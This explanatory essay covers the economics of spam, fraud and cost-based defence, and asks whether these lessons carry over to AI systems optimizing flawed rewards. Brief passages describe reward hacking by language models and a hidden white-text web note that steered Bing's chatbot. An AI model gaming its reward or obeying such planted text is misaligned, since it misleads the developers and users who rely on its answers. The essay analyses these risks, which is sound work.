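# Making Spam and Fraud Unprofitable: Attacker Economics and Whether It Carries Over to a Misaligned AI

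## What it means to make abuse unprofitable instead of impossible

Search engines, email services and payment networks provide things people want, such as a high place in search results, a spot in someone's inbox or a transfer of money. An *exploit* is a way to get a system's reward without providing what the system meant to reward. Operators can try to close every exploit. They can also use *cost-based defense*, which leaves some exploits open but makes them cost most attackers more than they bring in. Security researchers have studied cost-based defense since the 2000s, largely by working out what spammers and fraudsters spend and take in.

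Online sellers of counterfeit medicines, for example, leave the advertising to independent agents, who bring in customers through methods such as email spam and manipulated search results and typically earn 40% of each sale. In late January 2012 a seller called RxPayouts began asking new customers for scans of identity documents and credit cards. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain the rule mainly as an obstacle to undercover buyers. Brand owners were placing orders to find out which banks handled the sellers' payments, then getting the accounts closed. The rule infuriated the advertisers, one of whom wrote on a forum that only about a tenth of their orders still went through.

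An example with invented round numbers shows what that does to a spammer. Say a campaign costs $1,000 to run and brings in 100 orders of $100 each. If every order goes through, the 40% commission comes to $4,000 and the spammer makes a $3,000 profit. If only ten go through, the commission is $400 and the spammer loses $600. The spammer needs 25 orders to break even. An angry forum post is poor evidence for the exact size of the drop, but the conclusion holds as long as the drop is large. In both cases the spam is equally easy to send, it still reaches people, and some of them still want the pills, but in the second case the spammer loses money by sending it.

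A defender who wants to block every exploit has a much harder job, because they must judge every page, message and order correctly. In an open system these come from strangers in enormous numbers, so software has to judge them by signs that an attacker can study and imitate. Stricter rules also block honest people. RxPayouts, on the attackers' side, had the same problem when its rule for keeping out investigators also kept out paying customers. McCoy and colleagues remark that sellers have no perfect way to filter out undercover purchases, just as nobody has a perfect way to filter out spam.

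A service can block nearly all abuse by giving up openness. An inbox that accepts mail only from people in the owner's address book gets very little spam, and a search engine that covers only a hand-picked library has little junk in it. But then strangers cannot write to the owner, and new websites cannot find readers through the search engine.

Making abuse impossible and making it unprofitable overlap in practice, because a filter also raises the attacker's costs. If it stops 99 messages in 100, the spammer must send a hundred times as many to reach the same number of inboxes. The aims differ in what counts as success. An attempt to block everything has failed as long as one exploit works, but cost-based defense can succeed with many exploits open, provided that few attackers meet the profit condition, which requires their average gain, over failures as well as successes, to exceed their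 average cost. Its success therefore depends partly on the attackers, since the same filter might stop someone who needs to make money but fail to deter someone who doesn't.

### Search, email and payments

In search, the attackers are website owners and the people they hire, who want visitors they can turn into advertising income or sales. Search engine optimization (SEO), the business of getting pages to rank higher, is a multibillion-dollar industry, and part of it consists of pushing up pages that don't deserve it. Schneier and Donath (2024) describe how scammers adapted to search engines in *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*. Early search engines relied on keywords, so scammers hid misleading keywords in their pages. Google then introduced PageRank, which scores pages by how often a surfer who clicks on links at random would land on them. *The PageRank Citation Ranking*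 (1998) presents this score as a mechanical measure of the human interest and attention that a page attracts. Scammers responded with link farms, groups of pages that exist only to link to a target and so raise its score. They also posted links in the comment sections of other people's sites.

The search company can change its formula whenever it likes, keep the details secret, and demote or remove a site. Its corrections also have side effects on honest writers. Schneier and Donath describe how a rumor that Google counted time spent on a page led writers to pad their articles, which may be one reason online recipes so often start with pages of reminiscence. The same contest has begun over chatbots that answer questions from web pages. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl put a note on his website, in white text on a white background, asking Microsoft's Bing to mention that he was a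 time travel expert, and for a while its chatbot did. Subtler methods also work. *CHASE* (2026) summarizes research that found that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page can substantially change how visible it is in AI-generated answers.

Email spammers need a list of addresses and machines to send from, often a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This makes their advertising far cheaper than legitimate advertising. According to McCoy and colleagues, spammers have mostly worked through affiliate programs since at least 2005. The program runs the online shop, takes the payments and ships the goods, while independent spammers bring in customers on commission. Mail providers can refuse mail from known bad senders and filter the rest by its content. Other parties can act later in the process by taking away a web address or a bank account. How much that hurts the attacker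 depends on whether the lost resource is a bottleneck, meaning one that the attacker needs, has few substitutes for and can't replace quickly.

In payment fraud, some buyers use stolen cards, some sellers deliver fakes or nothing at all, and other fraudsters open false accounts or break into real ones. A cardholder can often dispute a charge months later, and if the merchant has vanished by then, the merchant's bank bears the loss. Banks and payment processors therefore charge for risk. McCoy and colleagues report that a low-risk shop might pay under 2% of its revenue for card processing, while a processor that caters to high-risk merchants might charge 10% or more. Such processors also commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days against later losses. Merchants check whether the location of the buyer's computer fits the shipping address and the card's address. Even sellers of counterfeit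 software run these checks, because disputed charges cost them money too. Defenders against payment fraud can directly put a price or a delay on a transaction, which is harder to do with a web page.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In all three settings the defender judges by a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the defender wants, such as links for the quality of a page or matching addresses for an honest buyer. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once it is optimized. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control the outcome.

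The collapse can happen in several ways, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- **Regressional.** The measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the top scorers also picks the lucky ones. If the quality of pages and the noise in their scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a page that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better. Any inexact measure has this problem.
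- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range and comes apart from it at the extremes, like a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure in a way that leaves the goal alone, like a teacher who changes the students' test scores and has taught them nothing.
- **Adversarial.** Another party, with goals of its own, games the measure.

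The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law covers most of what happens in search, and Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of it. The defender has a goal $G_R$ but can only see a metric $M_R = G_R + X$, where $X$ is an irrelevant factor that also raises the score. The attacker knows this, has a goal $G_A$, and picks out cases by a metric $M_A = G_A \cdot X$.

In search, $X$ might be how much more a page repeats a search term than its subject calls for, and $G_A$ what the page earns for a spammer. If $X$ is negative as often as positive over all pages, then $M_A$ and $G_A$ have no correlation, and repeating words earns the spammer nothing. But the search engine shows people only the pages where $M_R$ is high, and $X$ tends to be high in those pages too. Among the pages people see, $M_A$ and $G_A$ rise together. The spammer makes pages that combine a sales pitch with a lot of repetition,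 and the search engine selects them.

This also explains why a proxy can look sound until someone starts to use it. The relationship between a page's words and its subject held for pages that people had written for readers. Nobody had tested it on a page that says "cheap flights" four hundred times, because nobody had a reason to write one before keyword search. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) classes keyword stuffing as adversarial Goodhart and treats it as a constant danger for any technical proxy for relevance. Keeping the proxy secret does not work when there are many intelligent adversaries. Choosing a proxy they have little control over is more promising. Links looked like a good candidate because other people decide whether to link to a page, but link farms and comment spam showed that a page's author could gain a lot of control over them too.

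### Why search comes up in arguments about AI

AI developers train their systems on proxies too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses $r^*$ for what the developers actually want from a model's answers and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward they can compute, built from human ratings, ratings by other AI models, or programs that check answers. Early in training, a higher $\tilde{r}$ goes with better answers. Under strong optimization, the model moves toward kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's own training, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is extremal Goodhart. Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning that an AI system scores well by exploiting flaws in how it is scored instead of doing the task.

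Search ranking is a proxy that people have attacked for money for about three decades, while engineers have kept correcting it. People still find things with search engines, and some take this as evidence that Goodhart failures are manageable. On this view, a measure doesn't have to be perfect as long as engineers can notice the worst abuses and fix them before they do serious damage, and AI developers can do the same with their rewards.

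The comparison is older than today's language models, and an early version from 2010 drew the opposite lesson. It likened Google to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its goal. The argument began with herring gull chicks, which peck more eagerly at a long red stick with stripes than at their mother's beak. According to the argument, links had been a sign of quality because people placed them for their own reasons. Once website owners learned that Google used links, they started making them for Google, and the web filled up with links that were the equivalent of striped sticks.

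Two other points in that argument matter for cost-based defense. First, a manipulator can spend hours on a page that the ranking algorithm can give only a little computing time, so engineers target common, crude tricks and knowingly let subtler ones pass. Second, a more complicated ranking formula drives out amateurs, which leaves more money for the professionals who stay. Raising the cost of an exploit can therefore make it more profitable for those who can still afford it. The bleak conclusion was that a proxy had changed what people put on the web, even though the algorithm was far less intelligent than a human and people supervised it constantly. The evidence was a set of examples, including a content company that paid about $5 an article and expected five articles an hour. It did not include a measurement of how much worse search results had become.

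The optimists and the pessimists mostly look at the same facts but judge them by different standards. Search has done well if the standard is whether people can still find what they need, but badly if it is whether the measure left what it measured unchanged, as the padded recipes show. The choice of standard matters a great deal for AI, because a steady level of damage may be acceptable in search results but unacceptable in a system that runs something important.

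The source of the pressure also differs. In search, many outside parties try to game the measure, each for its own reasons and at its own expense. Research on reward hacking, as *CHASE* notes, mostly concerns a single model trained against a proxy reward. Cost-based defense depends on the spammer wanting profit, having a limited budget, and being able to do something else when spam stops being profitable. An AI that optimizes a flawed measure could be a training process that adjusts a model toward higher scores, a trained model that cheats on the tasks people give it, or an agent with long-term aims of its own. It is far from obvious that any of these resembles a spammer in the relevant ways, so the success of search engines and spam filters may depend on features of human attackers that an AI optimizer lacks.

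## When an attack pays

Whether cost-based defense works depends on how much attackers spend and earn. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, analyzed both in a series of papers between 2010 and 2014. He began by asking why only a small fraction of the roughly two billion people using the internet came to harm in any given year, even though most of them ignored most security advice.

The usual way of thinking about security makes this hard to explain. It imagines one attacker who tries every exploit on one victim until something works, so closing nine gaps out of ten does the victim no good. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that this cannot describe the whole internet, because there are too few attackers to go around. Even if two million people made a living from online crime, each would have a thousand users to deal with. He therefore treats the attacker as a business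 that has to meet the profit condition:

$$E\{G\} - C > 0$$

Here $E\{G\}$ is the average gain from an attack, including failed ones, and $C$ is the average cost, which includes finding people worth attacking, carrying out the attack, and turning access into money.

Whether an attack pays can depend on the cost of turning access into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, a person (often an unwitting one) who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule is good for one or two transfers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief pays $1,000 for a thousand passwords, and five of them open accounts with $500 to take. Before the cost of mules, the thief makes $1,500. If each transfer uses up a mule who costs $400 to recruit, the thief loses $500. Herley thinks the shortage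 of mules explains why criminals reportedly sell stolen bank credentials for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

The profit condition rules out no attacks if the gain is infinite or the cost is zero. An attacker who values success without limit will accept any cost, and one who can try for free will try everything, so the defender is back to closing every exploit. Herley takes it as obvious that no attack has an infinite payoff, which is fair for money but less clear for attackers who want something else. He does argue that the cost is never zero. If spam were free to send, spammers would send so much that it drowned out all other traffic, and they don't. Someone also has to build and maintain the software, and a program that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow. These arguments show that the cost is above zero but not by how much, and for some attacks it is very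 small.

### What a spam campaign earns

Herley calls an attack *scalable* if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the total cost:

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N)$$

Spam, phishing emails (which trick people into giving up passwords) and worms that spread by themselves are scalable attacks. Software does the work for each victim, so costs grow more slowly than the number of victims. Other attacks, such as looking over people's shoulders as they type or researching an employee before writing to them, cost about twice as much for twice as many victims. People see scalable attacks every day, but Herley argues that only a minority of attack types scale, because a single step that needs human effort for each target prevents it. Scalable attacks also attract attention. Writing to millions of people alerts defenders as well as rival criminals, who copy the method and drive down the value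 of whatever they all steal.

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured what one scalable attack, spam, brought in and how many emails it took to make a sale. They could not legally or ethically send spam themselves, so they altered spam that criminals were already sending.

The criminals used the Storm botnet, which had three layers. A few master servers issued the orders. Ordinary infected computers, called workers, sent the emails. Other infected computers, called proxies, passed orders down to the workers and reports back up. The Storm software made a computer a proxy if other machines on the internet could connect to it directly. So the researchers infected eight machines of their own, let them become proxies, and rewrote the orders passing through them. In orders to advertise the criminals' online pharmacy, they replaced its address with that of a copy they ran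 themselves.

The copy looked almost identical to the original, including the shopping cart, but visitors who clicked on "Checkout" got an error page, and the site never asked for a card number. The experiment did not change who received spam or how much they received, and those who clicked reached a harmless site. Automated visitors, mostly programs that security companies use to inspect links in spam, made about 87% of the page requests, and the researchers had to remove them.

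Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the workers had orders to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million, a little under a quarter. The researchers couldn't tell how many of those got past spam filters into an inbox. The emails brought 10,522 people to the site, and 28 of them tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. All but one wanted male-enhancement products. Their carts totaled $2,731.88.

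Whether that is a profit depends on the cost of sending. Kanich and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million emails. At $80, this campaign would have cost about $27,800. On a commission of 40% to 50%, the spammer would keep at most half of the revenue, or about $1,366. To break even, a spammer who bought the sending would have needed a price about 20 times lower, or roughly $4 per million emails. Even a spammer who kept all the revenue would have needed a price about 10 times lower.

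Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, which suggests that somebody was making money. The researchers think the botnet's owners were sending it for themselves, because the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread the Storm software, which only the owners had a reason to send. The owners would have paid only the cost of running the botnet, which the researchers guess was about the wages of two or three good programmers, so a campaign that would ruin a spammer paying retail prices could still be profitable for them. The eight proxies handled an estimated 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have taken in about $7,000 a day on average. If it had run nonstop at the pace of its active days, it would have taken in $3.5 million a year, with about half going to the pharmacy.

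Kanich and colleagues call their result a single data point and strongly caution others against using its rates for any other campaign. They inferred the 28 purchases, and some of those buyers might have given up at the payment form or had a card declined, in which case the spam earned even less. They also couldn't see repeat orders, which would raise the revenue. Because the count is so small, repeating the experiment under identical conditions could easily have produced 19 purchases, or 40. Even with 40, the price would have had to fall about 14-fold for the campaign to avoid a loss, so the loss at retail prices doesn't depend much on the exact count. The $80 price is a less reliable part of the estimate because it rests on hearsay.

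Later estimates also suggest that spam is a fairly small business. Herley cites research that put the revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

The Storm figures also show how much reach an attacker gives up by working on victims individually. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, supposes that the spammer just broke even, spending about $2,800 to reach 350 million people. An attacker who spends an hour on each target, at the US minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same money, so the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. A better success rate can make up for some of this, but in one experiment personalized phishing emails fooled only 4.5 times as many recipients as generic ones (72% versus 16%). Personalizing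 the spam by hand would not be profitable either. The campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so even a 4.5-fold improvement would justify spending less than three thousandths of a cent more on each. Only software could personalize emails that cheaply, and language models have since lowered the price of doing so.

An attacker with a cost per target therefore needs victims who have far more to lose than the average person. Such victims are rare, because a few very rich people pull the average up so far that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

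### Finding people worth attacking

Rich people are easy to identify, but that doesn't make them viable targets, since the attacker also has to get the money out. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out what happens when an attacker cannot tell in advance who is viable. Say a fraction $d$ of the population consists of viable targets. Each yields a net gain $G$, and an attack on anyone else loses the cost $C$. The average return per person from attacking everyone is then $d \cdot G - (1-d) \cdot C$, which is positive only if

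$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If 1 person in 100 is viable, the attacker pays for 99 failures per success, so each success has to earn 99 times the cost of an attempt. When an attempt costs almost nothing, as with spam, the required density of viable targets is close to zero and it makes sense to attack everyone. An attacker whose attempts cost real money has to choose targets, and needs clues about who is worth attacking.

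The same clues become less reliable as viable targets get rarer. In Herley's example, a set of clues gives a 90% chance that a target is viable when 1 person in 100 is viable. He calculates that the same clues give a chance of 0.09% when only 1 in 100,000 is viable. His shortcut formula exaggerates the drop because it is accurate only when the chances are small. The full calculation still gives only about 0.9%.

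A clue might apply to 89.1% of viable targets and 0.1% of everyone else. Among 10 million people, if 1 in 100 is a viable target, the clue picks out 89,100 viable targets and 9,900 others, so nine in ten of the people it picks out are worth attacking. If only 1 in 100,000 is viable, it picks out 89 viable targets and 10,000 others. The clue is as accurate as before, but fewer than one in a hundred of the people it picks out are worth attacking, because viable targets are so much rarer.

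When viable targets (people who would fall for the attack) become rarer, an attacker who wants to maximize profit attacks only the people most likely to be viable, which spares many viable targets. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker gives everyone a score, and a random viable target outscores a random non-viable one 90% of the time. A success earns nine times what a failure costs. If 1 person in 10 is viable, the attacker does best by attacking 82% of the viable targets. If 1 in 100 is viable, the attacker does best by attacking only 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold.

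A limited budget makes attackers even more cautious. Suppose each attempt costs $20, one in a thousand succeeds, and the payoff makes this profitable on average. An attacker who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. After a long run of failures, the attacker also can't tell whether the plan is bad or they have just been unlucky. Better clues about whom to target would help, but learning which clues are good takes a large collection of past victims, which an attacker who can't find victims doesn't have.

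Herley uses this to explain why scam emails that promise a share of a stranded fortune in return for help releasing it so often mention Nigeria. On a website that collected such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. By then the scam was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to anyone who typed the country's name. A scammer already lying about millions of dollars and corrupt officials could easily claim to be writing from Portugal instead.

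Sending the email costs next to nothing, but the scammer then has to spend days or weeks writing to each person who replies, and most will catch on before they send any money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each correspondence costs $20 of the scammer's time and each victim eventually pays $2,000. A believable email draws 1,000 replies, and eight of those people pay, so the scammer takes in $16,000 and spends $20,000. An absurd email about Nigeria draws only 100 replies, but five of those people pay, so the scammer takes in $10,000 and spends $2,000. The absurd email makes more money from fewer victims because skeptical people don't reply to it, so the scammer spends no time on them.

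The explanation is elegant and fits the scam's costs. But Herley did not compare how much two versions of an email earned, and scammers copying one another would produce the same pattern. The underlying point about costs doesn't depend on this explanation, and it suggests that defenders could fight back by adding people who look like viable targets but aren't. Hobbyists called scam-baiters already do this when they string scammers along, and Herley suggests that banks could create phantom accounts. In his model this works especially well when viable targets are already rare. Cutting their density from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million can reduce the number of victims about a thousandfold.

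### Why most people aren't hacked

Attackers' trouble in picking targets also bears on Herley's original puzzle. People often say that security is only as strong as its weakest link, meaning that an attacker will find the one gap that a victim has left open. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, accept this for a single attacker who is after one particular person. They argue that someone who attacks a crowd faces a *sum of effort* instead, because the return depends on how careful all of those people are, taken together. In simplified notation, an attack on a crowd pays if

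$$(1 - s)\sum_i p_i G_i > C$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ falls for the attack, $G_i$ is what the attacker would gain from that person, $C$ is the cost of attacking the whole crowd, and $s$ is the chance that someone else, such as a bank's fraud department, steps in. Each person who takes care lowers the sum a little.

Their best example is a customer who has $100 in a bank account and uses their dog's name as the password. Someone who knows the dog's name could easily take the money. But suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their password, 1% have the dog's name somewhere a program could find it, and 1% have a bank username that a program could find. If these are independent, all three are true of one person in a million. If 100 criminals try this attack, they all break into the same account, and each gets an average of $1 for looking up a million people, or less if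 the bank detects the fraud.

So a careless person can be safe because other people are careful. If everyone else chooses a strong password, guessing common passwords stops being profitable, and the last person who uses "abcdefg" is safe too. Nearly everyone can even be careless and still be safe, provided they are careless in different ways. One person uses a dog's name, another a football team and another a wedding date, and none of these habits is common enough to make an attack profitable.

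The account explains how password reuse can be common while few users are harmed by it. A survey that Florêncio and Herley cite found that 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, while other estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account each year below 5%. But the explanation depends on attackers being unable to identify vulnerable people cheaply. If a program could look up dogs' names, usernames and balances at almost no cost, each careless person would face something much closer to the single determined attacker of the weakest-link story. Bank customers also owe some of their safety to $s$, since a good fraud department protects careful and careless customers alike.

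### Arrest and better alternatives

The profit condition leaves out two things that matter to most criminals: the risk of punishment and what else they could do with their time. The economist Gary Becker included both in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats crime as a choice that people make by weighing costs and benefits. A simple version of his deterrence condition says that an offense is worth committing if

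$$(1 - p)\,G - p\,F - C > W$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting caught, $G$ is the gain, $F$ is the penalty, $C$ is the cost and $W$ is the value of the outside option, the best thing the offender could do instead. This version assumes that offenders who get caught lose what they took. In Becker's own formula they keep it and pay the penalty out of it, and he works with utility instead of money, so that a person's attitude to risk counts too.

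Suppose a fraud brings in $1,000, costs $300 to carry out, and carries a 10% chance of being caught and fined $2,000. The fraudster keeps the money only if not caught, so the expected gain is $900. Subtracting the $200 expected fine and the $300 cost leaves an expected profit of $400. That makes the fraud worthwhile for someone who could earn $100 from honest work in the same hours, but not for someone who could earn $500. A defense that stops people with good jobs available can therefore fail to stop people without them.

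If the chance of arrest and the value of the outside option are both zero, Becker's condition reduces to Herley's. Florêncio and Herley assume that online attackers face a negligible risk of arrest, so costs are their main deterrent. They contrast this with an earlier model by Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith, in which attacking costs nothing and the risk of capture deters attackers instead. Both models could be right about different crimes, since a spammer in a country that doesn't prosecute spammers is closer to Herley's attacker and a burglar is closer to Schechter and Smith's.

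The outside option can also be another attack. In 2010 researchers showed how to trick the card terminals used in much of Europe into accepting a stolen card without its PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves had little need for the trick, because European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't have that protection. An exploit can be profitable and still go unused because something easier pays better. The European banks were partly relying on the weakness of American cards, so improving those cards could have made the trick worth using.

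### What the model leaves out

Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude from their model attackers who act out of revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and those who are after one specific victim. They also exclude advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that work on a chosen target for months. The weakest link matters again against attackers like these, because they don't need to make money from many victims.

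The model also measures the attacker's profit, which can be a poor guide to the harm. Storm's operators had to send more than 12 million emails for each sale of about $100, while everyone else paid for filters and storage and spent time deleting the emails. Herley remarks that spam arguably does many times more harm to the people who ignore it than it earns from the people who respond. A defender who looks only at the spammer's earnings will therefore underestimate how much it is worth spending to stop the spam.

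Attackers can also misjudge their returns. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates the density of viable targets tenfold, the payoff fivefold, and the accuracy of the clues (99% instead of 90%). The actual return is almost 7,000 times smaller than expected. Such an attacker will lose money and probably quit, but only after harming victims, and a steady supply of overoptimistic newcomers could keep an unprofitable attack going for a long time. The profit condition is therefore better at predicting which attacks last than which ones people will try.

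The costs and gains also change over time. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one possible way to make money from a hijacked computer, and thought it worked best on people without good backups. It has since grown into a large criminal business that often targets companies. Victims send the money themselves, usually in cryptocurrency, so the criminals don't need a mule to move money out of anyone's bank account.

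## Finding the resource an attacker cannot cheaply replace

Money mules are scarce, so a bank changes little by canceling a thousand stolen passwords, but each mule it catches can stop a transfer or two. Mules are a *bottleneck* for password thieves, who need them and can't quickly find a substitute. A defender on a limited budget does best by looking for bottlenecks, because losing one hurts the attacker most.

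*Switching cost* is the money, time and lost income an attacker bears when someone takes a resource away and the attacker must replace it. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, split it into the price of the replacement and the revenue forgone while the attacker gets it. Revenue overstates the loss a little, since a shop with no sales also pays no commissions, so profit is the better measure. If a replacement costs $R$ and takes $t$ days to arrange, and the business normally makes a profit of $\pi$ a day, the switching cost is

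$$S = R + \pi t$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an online pill shop makes $5,000 a day in profit. If it loses its web address, it buys a new one for $1 and reopens ten minutes later, so the switching cost, including lost profit, is about $36. If it loses its bank, and finding another takes three weeks and $10,000 in fees, the switching cost is $115,000, more than 3,000 times as much. An attacker can also shorten the replacement time $t$ by paying for a spare in advance.

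Attackers depend on suppliers more than they used to, because few still do everything themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes a spammer who advertises fake handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a specialist, who pays for internet addresses to register them from, people to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and foreign SIM cards to receive confirmation codes. Defenders could go after any of these suppliers. But the spammer can usually find another supplier in the same market, so depending on a supplier doesn't necessarily make that supplier a bottleneck.

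### From an email to a bank in Baku

On October 27, 2010, a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a web address that someone had registered nine days earlier with a Russian company. The server that looked up the address was in China, the shop was on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page came from Turkey. Azerigazbank, a bank in Baku, Azerbaijan, collected the money. Ten days later the pills arrived in an envelope from Chennai, India.

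Levchenko and colleagues traced this chain for as much of the world's spam as they could, to find the step with the fewest alternatives. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam, some from companies that fight spam and some from copies of spamming software that they ran in a controlled environment. Their programs visited the sites behind 98% of the links and grouped pages with similar code, which led them to 45 affiliate programs and shop brands selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software.

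To find out which banks the sellers used, the researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a new card each time. The card issuer gave them records showing which bank had requested each payment. They placed the orders through internet connections near the delivery address, because the sellers' fraud checks might otherwise have rejected the orders. Of the 120 attempts, 76 were approved, and sellers collected the money for 56. All but seven of those 56 orders arrived.

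The 76 approved purchases went through only 13 banks. When the researchers weighted each program by the amount of spam that advertised it, three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the goods, and Azerigazbank alone for more than 60%. Because the weights are based on spam and not sales, a program that sent a lot of spam but sold little has a large effect on these percentages. The calculation also assumes that all the shops in a program use the same bank, which was true in nearly all of the researchers' repeat purchases.

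### Why concentration is not enough

Other parts of the chain were concentrated too. One Russian company, NauNet, registered almost 40% of the web addresses advertised in the spam, and more than 80% of the spam led to sites on just 100 machines. Someone looking only at concentration might have tried to shut down those 100 machines.

Spammers used the same few suppliers because they were convenient, but shutting those suppliers down would have achieved little, because replacements were cheap and easy to find. Thousands of companies rented out servers, some for as little as $30 a month, and criminals sold access to hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand. About 900 companies could register the most common kinds of web address, and many addresses cost under a dollar in bulk.

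Concentration describes the suppliers attackers use today, but whether a supplier is a bottleneck depends on which others they could switch to and how long switching would take. Money mules aren't concentrated, but they are a bottleneck because recruiting them takes time.

There are more banks than web address companies, but few banks will knowingly take on a seller of counterfeit medicine. Opening an account without a middleman involves the bank, the card network and a payment processor, and the checks take days or weeks. The researchers found no middleman who offered an account in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study, and many sellers stayed with the same bank throughout. Most of those that moved went to banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

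That is good evidence that few banks were available, but in early 2011 several of the largest pharmacy programs moved together from Azerigazbank to the newcomer, Bank Standard, which was also in Azerbaijan. They probably shared a middleman who arranged the move. They could evidently survive losing the most popular bank in the business.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that the American banks that issue customers' credit cards refuse certain payments to the handful of banks that served spammers, as they had already done for some online gambling. Defenders could update the list of blocked banks after a few test purchases, while sellers would need days or weeks to open each new account. Pressing the sellers' banks directly looked slower, partly because selling the goods might be legal where those banks were.

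### The McColo shutdown

In 2008 defenders took away a resource that was a bottleneck for attackers only briefly. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to criminals, including people who controlled botnets. Complaints about its customers had proved ineffective, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). Then the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both withdrew their service. McColo went offline on November 11, and six major botnets lost contact with the servers that controlled them.

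Google (2009), which filtered email for businesses, measured a 70% drop in spam. Spamhaus, an organization that publishes lists of known spam sources, saw a drop of about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thinks the low ones came from people who counted only the spam left after a blocklist had removed much of it. Clayton's figures from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers fit this explanation, because the spam that blocklists caught fell by a larger proportion than spam overall.

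The shutdown left the botnets intact. When McColo regained a connection through another company for a few hours, Spamhaus saw the infected computers sending spam again. The botnets' operators needed new control servers, and they gradually found some. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) put spam back at its old volume by the second half of March. If the volume climbed back steadily from the 70% drop, the shutdown spared people about six weeks' worth of spam, which is a good result for a decision by two companies, but a temporary one.

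Later shutdowns were even less effective. Spam recovered in less than a month after another provider, 3FN, went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host went down. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less, or running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to the next host. A resource's switching cost can therefore change. After the first shutdown, $t$ was about four months, and spammers then seem to have prepared for later ones.

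Defenders turned to the botnets next and disabled several large ones in late 2009 and early 2010. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported that spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year earlier. The comparison with 2009 slightly understates the effect of the takedowns, because in early 2009 spam was still recovering from the McColo shutdown. Google still concluded that spammers who lose one botnet buy, rent or deploy another.

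### When brand owners complained to Visa

Targeting banks was untested when Levchenko and colleagues published their study, but brand owners soon tried it on a large scale. A brand owner would buy from a shop selling counterfeits and report the shop to Visa or Mastercard. The card network traced the payment to the seller's bank and told the bank to fix the problem or face fines. In June 2011 Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that signed up new ones to have at least $100 million in capital.

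McCoy and colleagues had been buying from the same kinds of sellers for two years. They attempted 676 orders from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 sellers of pirated software, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint about it.

The researchers then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from a program that had stopped using an account. They compared accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that disappeared for other reasons, such as a bank's concerns or too many disputed charges. The number of accounts is in brackets.

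| Accounts that disappeared | Next purchase went through the same bank | Next purchase went through another bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no complaint (185) | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| All, complaint (48) | 10% | 69% | 21% |
| Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
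| Software, complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. More than a third of sellers got another account at the same bank when there was no complaint, but only a tenth did after one. Complaints did much less to stop sellers from taking payments at all. The overall failure rate rose from 18% to 21%, or ten failures instead of the nine or so expected at the lower rate. It didn't rise for pharmacies.

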